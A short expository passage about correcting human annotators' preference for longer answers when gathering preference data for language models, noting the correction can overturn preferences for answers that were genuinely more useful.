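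Developers could try the same approach with language models by measuring annotators' bias towards length on questions that have correct answers, then subtracting it on open-ended ones. If the bias is the same on both kinds of question, the correction recovers annotators' real preferences. But if annotators chose a longer answer to an open-ended question because the extra detail was useful, the correction can reverse a preference that was right.
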